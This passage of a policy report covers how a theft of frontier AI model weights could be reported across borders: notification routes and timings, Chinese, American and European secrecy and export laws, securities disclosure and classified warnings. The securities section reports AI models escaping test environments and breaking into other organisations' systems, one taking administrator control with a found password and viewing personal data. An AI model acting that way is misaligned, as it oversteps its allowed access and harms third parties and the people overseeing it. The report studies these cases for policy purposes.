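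The two sides disagree less about a short technical notice than about a full account of what went wrong. A government can object to a company telling foreigners how its security failed, while accepting that other countries may see a list of addresses to block. In the most promising design, therefore, the company notifies its government and the international body at the same time, and the body waits four hours before sending a provisional notice with technical details only. The home government can stop the notice during those four hours by giving a specific reason, such as an operation against the thief. The body should record the objection, which should expire after 12 hours unless officials renew it.

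The United States and China might accept direct reporting by companies for warnings to third countries while keeping their own line for messages to each other. If they refuse, they could still agree to let a company report directly when its home government has not answered within eight hours. That is a smaller concession, because companies would never bypass a government that keeps its desk staffed.

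### How long each route takes in the weekend theft

The calculation starts at midnight on Friday, when the developer confirms the theft, and ends when someone warns the hospital. It uses these assumptions:

- The developer sends its prepared notice within 1 hour.
- A duty officer in Washington opens it after half an hour. If nobody is on duty, someone opens it at 9 a.m. on Monday, which is 14:00 UTC.
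- The home government needs 7 hours to check the notice and decide to alert others.
- The international body needs 1 hour to confirm who sent the notice and sort it.
- An alert takes half an hour to reach other countries' contact points.
- The hospital's government needs 2 hours to reach the hospital.

| Route | Hours until the hospital knows | Time (UTC) | Compared with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
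| Home government, desk staffed | 1 + 0.5 + 7 + 0.5 + 2 = 11 | Saturday 11:00 | 25 hours before |
| Home government, desk closed for the weekend | 62 + 7 + 0.5 + 2 = 71.5 | Monday 23:30 | 35.5 hours after |
| Direct, body alerts at once | 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 4.5 | Saturday 04:30 | 31.5 hours before |
| Direct, body waits 24 hours for the state to verify | 1 + 1 + 24 + 0.5 + 2 = 28.5 | Sunday 04:30 | 7.5 hours before |
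| Both at once, body waits 4 hours | 1 + 1 + 4 + 0.5 + 2 = 8.5 | Saturday 08:30 | 27.5 hours before |
| Direct only after 8 hours without an answer | 1 + 8 + 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 12.5 | Saturday 12:30 | 23.5 hours before |

Whether someone is on duty matters more than whether the warning goes directly or through the home government. A well-run government desk gets the warning to the hospital a full day before the attack, and much sooner than an international body that copies the WHO's 24-hour verification rule. A closed desk delays the warning by 60.5 hours, so the direct route is valuable mainly as a backup.

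All six routes end at the same contact point in the hospital's country, so a second route can't help if that contact point is closed. Suppose each desk is open nine weekends in ten, independently of the others. The warning gets through on the state route alone 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). With two routes, at least one sending desk is open 99% of the time, but the warning still gets through only 89% of the time (0.99 × 0.9). To do better, the body would need a second contact in each country, such as the national computer security team.

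### The first message

The nuclear convention is a good model for a first message because it asks only for data "as then available". A state gives the time, place and nature of the accident, the facility, the known or assumed cause, the likely development and any protective measures, and adds more later. An AI message can be as short. The developer's own notice would go to its government and the body, and the version that crosses borders could fit on a telephone screen:

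- **Case:** a number that every later message repeats, and a call-back number that the sender registered beforehand
- **Event:** someone has copied the weights of a frontier model; first alarm Friday 18:00 UTC, confirmed at midnight
- **Danger:** whoever has the copy can attack hospital networks, possibly within hours
- **Unknown:** who took it, where the copy is and who the targets are
- **Action:** search for traffic to the listed addresses, and put hospital security staff on call
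- **Sharing:** governments may pass this to hospitals and cloud providers, but not to the public
- **Next update:** Saturday 06:00 UTC

The duty officer should ring the registered call-back number before forwarding anything, because a forged report that a rival's model has been stolen could cause real damage. The message leaves out the company's name and any guess about the thief. Xiyue proposes that a later report rank the competing explanations, give confidence levels and preserve disagreements among investigators. Those details are useful on Saturday afternoon, but nobody should delay the first message to include them.

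### Testing whether anyone answers

Contact lists go out of date quickly. In 2023, only half of the WHO's focal points updated their contact information, though some of the rest may have had nothing to change. ReCAAP's published list marks only Germany's number as a 24/7 service, and several other entries give ordinary webmail addresses. Many of the listed offices are operations centres that presumably answer at night, but a caller can't tell from the list which ones do.

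The only way to find out is to call them. The IMB's centre took part in 101 emergency drills with ships in 2025, and the WHO held its first annual exercise for focal points in South-East Asia in 2023. An AI channel needs at least these tests:

| Test | How to run it | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Night call | Ring each desk at a random hour, including weekends | Someone with authority to forward an alert answers within 15 minutes |
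| Full route | A developer sends a marked test message at 7 p.m. on a Friday in Washington | A hospital abroad confirms receipt within 12 hours |
| Closed desk | The home government's desk deliberately doesn't reply | The body sends its provisional notice on time |
| Forgery | An outsider sends a plausible false alert | The duty officer calls the registered number and stops it |
| Three states | A provider and its customer report the same event to different governments | All the desks attach both reports to one case within 2 hours |

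Night test calls should be weekly. A desk that answers only 90% of the time has a 28% chance of passing 12 monthly tests in a row (0.9 to the power of 12), so a perfect year of monthly tests would be weak evidence that the desk is reliable. Its chance of passing 52 weekly tests in a row is about 0.4%. Each call takes a few minutes, and one on a Thursday morning might have shown OpenAI that nobody was watching the Australian inbox it was about to use.

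The results should go to every participating company and government. A developer that knows its home government missed three of the last ten calls will send its notice both directly and through that government, and officials who see their score next to other countries' have a reason to add night staff. Routine contact also helps. Health focal points in the Western Pacific contacted one another about 273 events, many of them ordinary cases of tuberculosis or measles, so staff were already used to calling their counterparts abroad.

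## Sending a report abroad under secrecy and data-export laws

A foreign emergency desk, even one staffed around the clock, is of little use if the company can't lawfully tell it what has happened. A notice about stolen weights may contain personal data, customers' messages, state secrets or hacking tools that need an export licence, and a different law covers each. American and European laws mostly restrict particular items in a notice, while Chinese laws are broad enough that a company might hesitate to send the notice at all.

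### What Chinese law restricts

| Rule | What it restricts | Who can permit disclosure, and how quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving foreign courts or law enforcement data stored in China | A "competent authority", with no deadline |
| Rules on data exports | Sending "important data" to anyone abroad | The Cyberspace Administration, within 45 working days of accepting an application |
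| State Secrets Law, Articles 13 and 37 | Giving state secrets to foreign bodies | The authorities responsible for secrecy, with no deadline |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Article 4 | Colluding with foreigners to illegally provide secrets, intelligence or other data relating to national security | No procedure for approval |
| National Intelligence Law, Article 7 | Revealing the secrets of intelligence work, which everyone must also assist | No procedure for approval |
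| Software flaw rules of 2021, Articles 7 and 9 | Giving details of an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker | No procedure for approval, but the ban ends once the flaw is public |

Article 36 applies only to data requested by or sent to "foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities", in China Justice Observer's translation. The FBI clearly qualifies, but a health ministry or an international alerting body probably doesn't. The ban also follows a sentence about foreign requests for data, so a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover a warning nobody asked for. Few companies would want to test that argument, since a breach can cost up to RMB 5 million (about $700,000), according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021). Asking permission is also hard because the law doesn't identify the competent authority (Gibson Dunn, 2021).

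China's State Secrets Law is vaguer. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) says the 2024 revision kept the original broad definition of a state secret, which includes scientific and technological matters. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* finds that the changes mainly affect government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. A developer with no government customers is therefore at less risk than one that works for the military, but neither developer can be sure that officials won't treat a model's ability to attack hospitals as a state secret.

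China's rules on software flaws are more precise. A company must report a flaw to the state within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (Schneier, 2021) notes that the company may also tell the product's maker, even if the maker is abroad.

A foreign law that orders a Chinese company to report could prompt Beijing to forbid the report. On 13 April 2026, China's State Council issued a decree against "improper" foreign jurisdiction, which took effect immediately, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). The law firm Fangda Partners explains that the council can now publish a notice prohibiting compliance with a foreign measure. Such a notice could, for example, bar a developer in Shanghai from sending a report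 that California demanded. A voluntary warning through an agreed channel is less likely to provoke a ban.

Critics' claims about these laws go well beyond the text. CSIS's *China's Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains* argues that the laws subordinate private interests to state security. If so, officials could order a developer to stay silent about a theft. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that China's Ministry of State Security exploits the flaws that companies submit. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) infers from a Microsoft report that Beijing is probably stockpiling these flaws. *China* (2024), by the French security firm Intrinsec, is more cautious about the rules' impact.

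The rules require companies to report flaws and do not mention using them in attacks, so the dispute is about what officials do with the reports. A foreign software maker should still assume that Chinese intelligence may learn of a flaw before the maker's customers have a fix.

### What American law restricts

| Rule | What it restricts | Who can permit disclosure, and how quickly |
|---|---|---|
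| Export Administration Regulations | Sending controlled hacking tools to the governments of listed countries | The Commerce Department, within 90 days |
| 18 U.S.C. 793 and 798, and the classification order of 2009 | Giving secret defence or classified information to people who aren't authorised to have it | The agency that classified it, whose head can act at once if lives are in danger |
| 18 U.S.C. 2705 and 2709 | Revealing a secret official demand for a customer's data | The court that ordered silence, or the FBI for its own letters, with no fixed time |
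| 18 U.S.C. 2702 | Giving a government the contents of customers' messages | The customer, or nobody if a US agency needs them in a life-threatening emergency |

US export law does not restrict most of what a warning would contain. Companies may describe an attacker's methods, name products that may have a flaw and tell network owners that someone may have broken in, according to *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. The bureau controls technical knowledge for developing intrusion software, but not when a company shares it with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or handling an incident. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) explains that this exclusion applies even if the recipient is a government.

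The tools themselves are harder to share. If the developer finds the program the thief used to control the hacked machines, sending a copy to a government in Country Group D, which includes China, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, generally requires a licence, even during an emergency. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* makes narrow exceptions for police and national incident response teams in a few of these countries. It counts international governmental organisations as government recipients, but the ban applies only to recipients "of" a listed country. An alerting body in Geneva therefore probably falls outside the ban, but the developer should settle that before an emergency.

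Under the same regulation, civil medical institutions don't count as government recipients, so the developer could usually send the program to a public hospital in Saudi Arabia but would need a licence to send it to the Saudi health ministry.

#### The Anthropic letter

The Commerce Department can also impose a much broader restriction overnight. On 12 June 2026, the department told Anthropic by letter that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide licence requirement on the department's grounds unprecedented, since one of the rules the department cited concerns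 military intelligence in particular countries.

If someone had stolen Mythos 5 that week, Anthropic's foreign engineers would have needed a licence to work with the model while investigating. The department exempted them on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to DW. The exemption for the company's own staff took 14 days, in a case that had the commerce secretary's personal attention.

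The letter's origin also gives developers a reason not to report flaws. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, the letter came after an American company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The officials had a serious risk to deal with, but a developer that finds a similar flaw in its own model now knows that reporting it to Washington might lead to the model being taken off the market.

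Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model over the internet is an export, because the user never receives the underlying technology. It considers access to the weights much more likely to qualify. An American rule briefly put model weights on the export control list, but the government never enforced it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November. A company can send an alert without sharing the weights or giving access to the model, so this dispute shouldn't delay one.

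#### Messages, gag orders and classified findings

American law lets a provider that believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury give the contents of a customer's messages to a "governmental entity". This exception doesn't cover disclosures to foreign governments, because the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* (2018) defines the term as American federal, state and local bodies. Under *Section 2702*, a foreign government needs an order covered by a special agreement with the United States. A cautious developer would assume the law also covers customers' conversations with its models.

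In the weekend theft, the cloud provider can avoid most of this problem. The files on its machines belong to its customer, the developer, which can consent to disclosure in its contract with the provider. If the thief rented machines under a false name, the thief is also a customer and won't consent. The provider would then give the thief's messages to an American agency and ask it to warn the hospital's government.

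A gag order usually forbids a company from revealing that officials have demanded data. It doesn't cover the company's own discovery of a theft. If the FBI has secretly asked the provider for the thief's account records, the provider can still report the transfer it saw at 18:00, but must leave out the FBI's request. The hospital's government might then contact the thief's internet company and spoil the investigation, so the provider should tell the FBI what it is about to send, without waiting for approval.

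Classification works similarly. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so the developer's own logs normally stay unclassified. But if a US agency tells the developer in confidence that a foreign intelligence service is behind the theft, the developer can't pass that on. It should therefore write its first notice before any classified briefing, or have someone who won't attend write it.

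### What European and British law restricts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts sending personal data outside the EU, whether to companies, governments or international organisations. Personal data can include the internet addresses in an alert and the name of a hospital employee whose account the thief used. Articles 44 to 46 require either an EU decision that the destination protects data adequately or suitable safeguards such as a contract.

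Article 49 makes exceptions, and the company doesn't have to ask anyone before relying on most of them. It does have to choose the right one:

- The exception for protecting someone's life sounds ideal, but it requires that the person whose data the company sends be unable to consent. A thief is able to consent, just unlikely to.
- A second exception covers important reasons of public interest that EU or national law recognises. Protecting a hospital from a cyberattack should qualify, so this is probably the best choice.
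- A third covers a company's own compelling interests. The company would have to inform the data protection authority and also the person concerned, who in this case might be the thief.

A company that gets this wrong risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, so its lawyers should choose the exception in advance. Britain has kept broadly the same structure in its own law.

Secrecy requirements can also restrict what a company reports. Under section 255(8) of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a company that the government has ordered to maintain a surveillance capability can't reveal the order without the Secretary of State's permission. The Act sets no deadline for giving permission. The EU regulation on cross-border electronic evidence, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to keep authorities' orders for data confidential.

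These rules rarely conflict with an alert, unless the thief got in through the surveillance system. In that case the developer could report the theft but not explain how it happened, and other companies with the same system would stay exposed unless the British government warned them.

### The theft in California and in Shanghai

The Californian developer can send its prepared notice soon after midnight on Friday. It needs to hold back only customers' messages, copies of the thief's tools, and anything the government told it in confidence. The provider's staff in Ireland should remove the names of unrelated people before sharing the addresses. None of this needs an official's signature, so secrecy law should delay the developer by minutes if it has prepared, and perhaps by a day if its lawyers first consider these questions on Saturday.

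In the second version, the developer is in Shanghai and keeps its weights in a data centre there. The first alarm comes at 2 a.m. on Saturday local time, and confirmation follows at 8 a.m. If the theft is serious enough that China's network rules require a report, the authorities should know by noon at the latest. The attack on the hospital begins at 8 p.m. on Sunday. Chinese officials therefore have 32 hours to warn other countries, but no Chinese law requires them to.

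The developer itself is in a much worse position because its lawyers can't rule out that the theft involves state secrets or national security data, and a mistake could send an employee to prison. AppInChina's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* shows that even inside China, a company's duty to tell people harmed by a data incident doesn't apply where another law forbids it.

The Shanghai developer still has one direct way to report abroad. If the thief used a flaw in an American company's software, the developer may tell that company at once, and the company can then warn its customers. The warning helps the hospital only if the hospital runs the same software and the thief uses the same flaw again. Neither the company nor its customers would learn from it that a dangerous model has been stolen.

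### Which parts of an alert can go

The table assumes that the company has no special permission and is writing to a government or international body, except where it names another recipient.

| Field | Californian developer | Shanghai developer |
|---|---|---|
| Case number, time and call-back number | Can usually go | Can usually go |
| The fact that someone has copied a model's weights | Can usually go | Needs permission in practice |
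| What hospitals should do | Can usually go | Can usually go |
| What the stolen model can do | Can usually go as a short description | Needs permission |
| Addresses and other traces | Can usually go, without unrelated people's details | Needs permission |
| An unpublished software flaw | Can usually go to those who will fix it | Can't go, except to the product's maker |
| A copy of the thief's tools | Can usually go to a hospital, but needs a licence for some governments | Needs permission |
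| Customers' messages | Can't go directly without the customer's consent or a valid order | Needs permission |
| Secret orders, classified findings and state secrets | Can't go unless the court or agency releases them | Can't go unless the state releases them |
| The weights | Can't go, and no recipient needs them | Can't go, and no recipient needs them |

"Needs permission" for the Shanghai developer often reflects unclear law more than a clear ban. A one-page notice from the Cyberspace Administration listing the fields developers may send could move several rows into the first group.

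### Getting permission before the emergency

American nuclear rules show how an advance licence could work. Under *Generally authorized activities*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, a company may help to prevent or correct a radiological emergency at certain foreign plants if it notifies the Energy Department in writing and the department doesn't object within 48 hours. The help can therefore go ahead even if no official is available to respond. Routine safety help needs written approval, which can take 45 days.

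But 48 hours' notice is too long for the weekend theft. A developer that gave notice at midnight on Friday could not send its alert until midnight on Sunday, 12 hours after the attack. An AI licence should let the company send the listed fields immediately and tell the department at the same time. The licence would cover only export law, so a company that held one could still break a gag order by mistake. A new letter like the one to Anthropic could also override the licence.

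Having the home government release the report solves more of these problems at once. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance, exports made for or on behalf of a US agency can go without a licence. The State Department or CAISI could therefore sign a standing request for each frontier developer to send emergency notices on its behalf. In China, government release is the only safe way to send most of the useful fields. But a government can refuse or not answer, and under Chinese law the company then has no lawful alternative.

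A treaty exemption would be the most secure remedy, and a partial precedent exists. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls, agreed in 2017 to exempt technology that companies exchange when they disclose flaws or respond to incidents. The American exclusion comes from that decision, according to the rule on GovInfo. The United States took about four years to adopt it, and China isn't a member of the group. The bilateral channel that Karson and Koh proposed would create no enforceable commitments, so it couldn't protect a company from prosecution in either country. The two governments would need to change their own laws or at least publish a promise not to prosecute.

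A pre-cleared form is quicker to agree on. Officials approve a set of fields once, and the company fills them in without asking again. The risk is that each agency deletes whatever worries it. The export office removes the tools, the data protection lawyers remove the addresses, and the security service removes the model's abilities. The hospital's government might then receive this:

> A technology company has experienced a data security incident. The relevant authorities are dealing with it. Increased vigilance is advised.

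A message can be lawful and true but still give a duty officer nothing to act on. It needs to include at least the danger, one thing to do about it, and a phone number for questions. Advice is often easier to clear for release than evidence. A company that can't send the thief's addresses may still be able to write "expect an AI-driven attack on hospital networks this weekend and restrict remote access now". Officials should test the reporting form by giving a completed copy to a hospital's night staff and asking what they would do next. If the staff can't answer, the agencies have to restore some of the detail they removed.

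## Handling securities disclosure

A listed company that is allowed to warn a foreign government may also have to tell the public. Securities law requires it to publish news that matters to investors, even if officials want to keep a theft quiet while they look for the thief. The company's lawyers may therefore want to hold the warning until the public statement is ready. American law doesn't require that delay, which in the weekend theft would do far more harm than an early announcement.

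### What the American rule requires

Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to report material cyber security incidents publicly under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule sets no dollar threshold. The company has to consider harm to its reputation and customer relationships, and possible lawsuits, as well as its direct losses. An unlikely loss can be material if it would be ruinous. The theft of a frontier developer's best model would very likely be material, since that model is much of what investors are paying for.

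The company has four business days to file from when it decides that the incident is material, rather than from when it discovers the incident (Sivesind, 2025, *New U.S. SEC Cybersecurity Rules Require Prompt Disclosures*). It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay", and the SEC has warned boards not to postpone the meeting at which they would make it. If the developer in the weekend theft decides on Friday evening or at any time over the weekend, its filing is due on Thursday, more than four days after the attack on the hospital.

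The filing must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its actual or likely effect on the company. If the company doesn't know the effect yet, it can say so and amend the filing later. It may leave out technical details that would hinder its response, such as how the attacker got in.

When the SEC adopted the rule, it said that a company may alert governments and similar companies immediately, before deciding whether an incident is material, as long as the alert doesn't delay that decision. This addresses the worry lawyers may have that telling a government first amounts to admitting that the incident is material. They may also worry about favouring one audience over another, because Regulation FD stops companies from giving material news privately to brokers, fund managers and shareholders who are likely to trade on it. Officials and hospitals usually belong to none of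 these groups.

Some cloud providers own shares in AI developers. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of one class of its shares as mainly "strategic business partners". A developer should therefore sign a confidentiality agreement in advance with any shareholder on its alert list, so that alerting them does not violate Regulation FD.

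### Delay for national security

Only the US Attorney General can postpone the filing, by telling the SEC in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can add another 30, and then a final 60 in extraordinary cases that involve national security. The company requests a delay through the FBI, and the four-day filing period keeps running while it waits for an answer. Under Justice Department guidelines, the danger must come from publication rather than from the incident itself. A foreign government that wants to delay publication has to persuade the US government, and it is unclear whether a risk to patients abroad would be enough.

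In April 2024, the telephone company AT&T learned that a criminal claimed to have copied its customers' call records from a cloud platform. The Justice Department approved delays in public disclosure in May and June, and AT&T disclosed the incident on 12 July, 84 days after it learned of the claim.

The breach at F5, a networking equipment maker, is a closer match for the weekend theft. On 9 August 2025, F5 learned that hackers working for a state had got into its systems, where they copied source code and details of flaws it had not yet fixed. The Justice Department approved a delay on 12 September, and F5 disclosed the breach on 15 October. It released software fixes the same day, and CISA ordered federal agencies to install them. This was a good use of the delay, because customers could protect themselves as soon as other attackers learned of the theft. But anyone who bought F5 shares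 during those 67 days paid too much, as the price fell by about a tenth the day after the disclosure.

### When the company's own model does the harm

The rule was written with intruders in mind, but it also covers accidents. It applies to an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. The systems can belong to someone else, so a developer must report a theft from a cloud provider's machines.

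A model that leaves its test environment and attacks another company is harder to classify. The victim may have to report the harm to its systems, but the developer has an incident of its own only if the model also endangered the developer's systems or data. OpenAI's agents probably did, since they took control of a service in its research network before they reached Hugging Face. The rule did not apply, however, because neither company was listed. A model that gave someone expert help with a biological weapon would fall outside Item 1.05, even if the share price fell sharply as a result.

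Meta and Google's parent company were publicly listed when Meta's and Google's models broke into other organisations. The public accounts mention statements to the press but no Item 1.05 filing. The companies may well have been right not to file, because a break-in serious for a small victim can be trivial for shareholders in a company worth trillions. Officials therefore shouldn't expect to learn about incidents at the largest developers and cloud providers from stock-market filings.

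### How the rule has worked

Between December 2023 and early 2025, 54 companies made 80 filings about cyber incidents, according to ComplianceHub's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules*. Only 26 used Item 1.05, which is for material incidents. Some early filers used it out of caution. Microsoft did so in January 2024, a week after it found that Russian state hackers had read its executives' email, although it reported no material effect on its operations. That May, an SEC official asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had judged material and to announce others under a different item. The count excludes any companies that should have filed but didn't.

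Disclosing an incident quickly makes errors more likely. UnitedHealth filed within a day or so of discovering the February 2024 attack on its payments subsidiary, Change Healthcare, and said it suspected a "nation-state" attacker, but the attacker turned out to be a criminal gang. If an AI developer made the same mistake about stolen model weights, it would be publicly accusing a foreign government while diplomats were trying to get that government's help.

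Industry has tried to get rid of the rule from the start. DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC’s cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) describes a failed attempt in Congress to repeal it and SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda's objection that companies must predict an incident's effects and then keep reassessing them. In their 2025 *Joint Petition for Rulemaking*, banking associations asked the SEC to abolish the incident reports for both American and foreign companies. The rule was still in place in April 2026, when SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asked for changes to it and to the similar duty on foreign companies listed in the United States. A company should check the current text before it puts the four-day deadline in its plan.

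### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), so these disclosure rules now apply to one of the main frontier developers. Before the sale, it had to tell buyers about the risks. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages.

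Anthropic warned that it can't predict who would pay if an autonomous agent did harm. It is unsettled whether the law would treat an AI system like an online platform, whether an agent's act counts as a product or a service, and when that act binds the person who deployed the agent. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that the limits on liability in Anthropic's contracts may not hold. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Large uninsured losses are a clear reason to treat an incident as material.

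The prospectus also covers events that had already happened. Four models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One used a password it had found to take administrator control of another organisation's system, and viewed one person's personal data. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) calls these failures previously undisclosed, but they are probably the break-ins Anthropic had announced over the summer. Anthropic was wise to include them. In 2024 the software company Unisys paid the SEC $4 million, partly for describing cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew that intruders had already got in.

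EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against weight theft. A company that has told investors about such a delay would struggle to argue that an actual theft, such as the weekend one, was immaterial.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic played down the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly, while Nolan thought the risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest any company had made before going public. A company has a selfish reason to list every risk, because investors who were warned find it harder to sue. A long list is therefore weak evidence of candour, and a prospectus cannot serve as an emergency alert.

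### The European rule

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation has no separate rule for cyber incidents. A company that has listed its shares in the EU must publish "inside information" as soon as possible, meaning precise, unpublished information about the company that would probably move the share price significantly. The incident need not affect the company's own systems, so an attack by its model on a third party can count, as can the model's help with a weapon.

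The company may delay publication on its own authority if it meets three conditions:

- Immediate publication would probably harm its legitimate interests.
- The information doesn't contradict what the company last told the public on the subject. This test replaced a broader one about misleading the public in June 2026.
- The company can keep the information confidential.

Under the European rule, a company tells the market regulator about the delay when it publishes the information. This suits an emergency better than the American rule in one respect, because the company does not have to reach an official outside office hours. It is also easier to abuse, because the company that benefits from the delay judges whether it is justified.

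The regulation wouldn't apply to a Californian developer listed only in New York, but it would apply to a cloud provider such as OVHcloud, which is listed in Paris. OVHcloud could warn the authorities in confidence, but it would have to publish the news quickly if it leaked.

### From Friday's alarm to Thursday's deadline

The weekend theft begins while New York markets are still trading. The table assumes that the developer wants to publish before trading resumes, which is earlier than the law requires.

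| Time (UTC) | The market | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:00 | Open for three more hours | The provider calls the developer. Each company lists the people who know and bars them from trading. |
| Midnight | After-hours trading has an hour left | The developer sends its first notice to the authorities and the industry pool, and stops buying its own shares. |
| Saturday 02:00 | Closed | The developer tells the FBI that it may need a delay, and drafts a short public statement. |
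| Saturday 18:00 | Closed | Senior managers decide whether the theft is material. |
| Sunday 12:00 | Closed | The stolen model attacks the hospital. The developer updates its draft. |
| Monday 01:00 | Some overnight trading begins | The developer has published a press release by now, unless officials have asked it to wait. |
| Monday 14:30 | Regular trading opens | The developer has filed its Form 8-K. |
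| Thursday 22:30 | Open after hours | The last moment to file on time, if the Attorney General has not approved a delay. |

If the developer held back its alert until the press release, the hospital would not hear until at least 13 hours after the attack. The securities lawyers should therefore work alongside the people sending the alert but have no power to stop the alert.

By Monday, hundreds of people in several countries may know about the theft, and any of them could profit by betting against the developer's shares. Removing the company's name from the alert helps only a little, because few developers are listed. A trader could bet against all of them, and the theft might lower all their share prices. Ortutay reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could hurt Anthropic's own business. Trading a competitor's shares on inside information can also be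 illegal. In 2024 an American jury found a drug company executive liable for buying options in a rival after learning that his own employer was about to be sold.

The trading ban should cover the developer, its cloud providers, its listed competitors and prediction markets, which stay open at weekends. Before Anthropic was listed, Mowshowitz used prediction market prices to estimate how much a piece of news had changed its value. Each alert can carry a warning: "This may affect share prices. Do not trade on it or pass it to anyone who does not need it." American law forbids federal officials to trade on what they learn at work. Other countries' rules vary, so the agreement that creates the channel should contain the same ban and require each contact point to record who opened each alert.

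### If a foreign recipient leaks

If an official in the hospital's country tells a journalist about the theft on Saturday afternoon, the developer should publish its draft statement within the hour, even though American law may give it longer. The leak will already have alerted the thief, so the company gains little by staying silent, and a vague news report might lead investors to sell shares in the wrong company. If a leak comes during trading hours instead, the developer should also call the stock exchange, which can halt trading until the statement is out. Any disclosure delay that the Attorney General has granted would need immediate review, because the reason for it may no longer apply.

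After a leak, the developer must keep sending technical updates to governments, including the government of the country responsible, because the hospital is there. It could send that government only the addresses to block and the advice for hospitals. It could also leave its estimates of financial damage out of every alert, since duty officers don't need them.

### Investors and attackers

Shareholders have a strong claim to know when their company has lost its most valuable asset. Without a duty to publish, executives could withhold the news while investors bought shares at the old price. Publication also reaches customers and smaller companies that are not on any alert list.

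Criminals can exploit the disclosure duty, however. In November 2023, the ransomware gang ALPHV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not reported the gang's attack. The rule wasn't yet in force, but the gang understood that a deadline puts pressure on a victim. A thief can also learn from a public filing that the company has noticed the theft, and might then use the stolen model sooner or move the copy.

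That last danger is a good reason for a short delay if police are close to finding the copy. It is a poor reason for months of silence, since the thief already knows about the theft and the filing doesn't have to explain how it happened. In most cases the developer can protect investors with a statement that gives attackers almost nothing:

> On Friday we confirmed that someone had copied the weights of one of our AI models. We have told the authorities and are working with them. We consider the theft material and do not yet know its full effect on our business.

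## Sending classified warnings back to companies

By Saturday morning, the developer in the weekend theft has told the authorities what it knows. An intelligence agency may know something the developer needs, such as where the thief is running the model. If the agency learned this from an informant or an intercepted message, it is probably classified, and most of the people who could act on it aren't allowed to read it.

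A government can either give company staff security clearances or write a version of the warning without the classified details, and the United States does both.

### How company staff get access

To read a classified document, an American must normally have a personal clearance, usually Secret or Top Secret, and a work-related need to know what it says. The most sensitive intelligence, called sensitive compartmented information, requires further approval, and people may read it only in specially protected rooms.

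Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own initiative. Usually, an agency that wants to contract a company for classified work sponsors it for a facility clearance. Officials check who owns and runs the company, and the company appoints a security officer to oversee its cleared staff. The company also needs approved storage if it will keep classified documents on its premises.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has another programme for critical infrastructure companies, which does not require them to hold a classified contract. Federal officials who work with a sector nominate a company employee, and DHS sponsors a Secret clearance, according to DHS's *Private Sector Clearance Program for Critical Infrastructure*. DHS also takes on duties that would otherwise fall to the company's security officer, under a federal rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *DHS CCIPP*. The statute in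 Counsel Stack's *Clearances* extends the application process to "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate", so DHS could admit frontier developers without designating them as critical infrastructure. However, a Secret clearance may not be enough, because intelligence about foreign hackers is often classified at a higher level.

ClearanceJobs reports the latest average waits for company employees who apply through the Defense Department:

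| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

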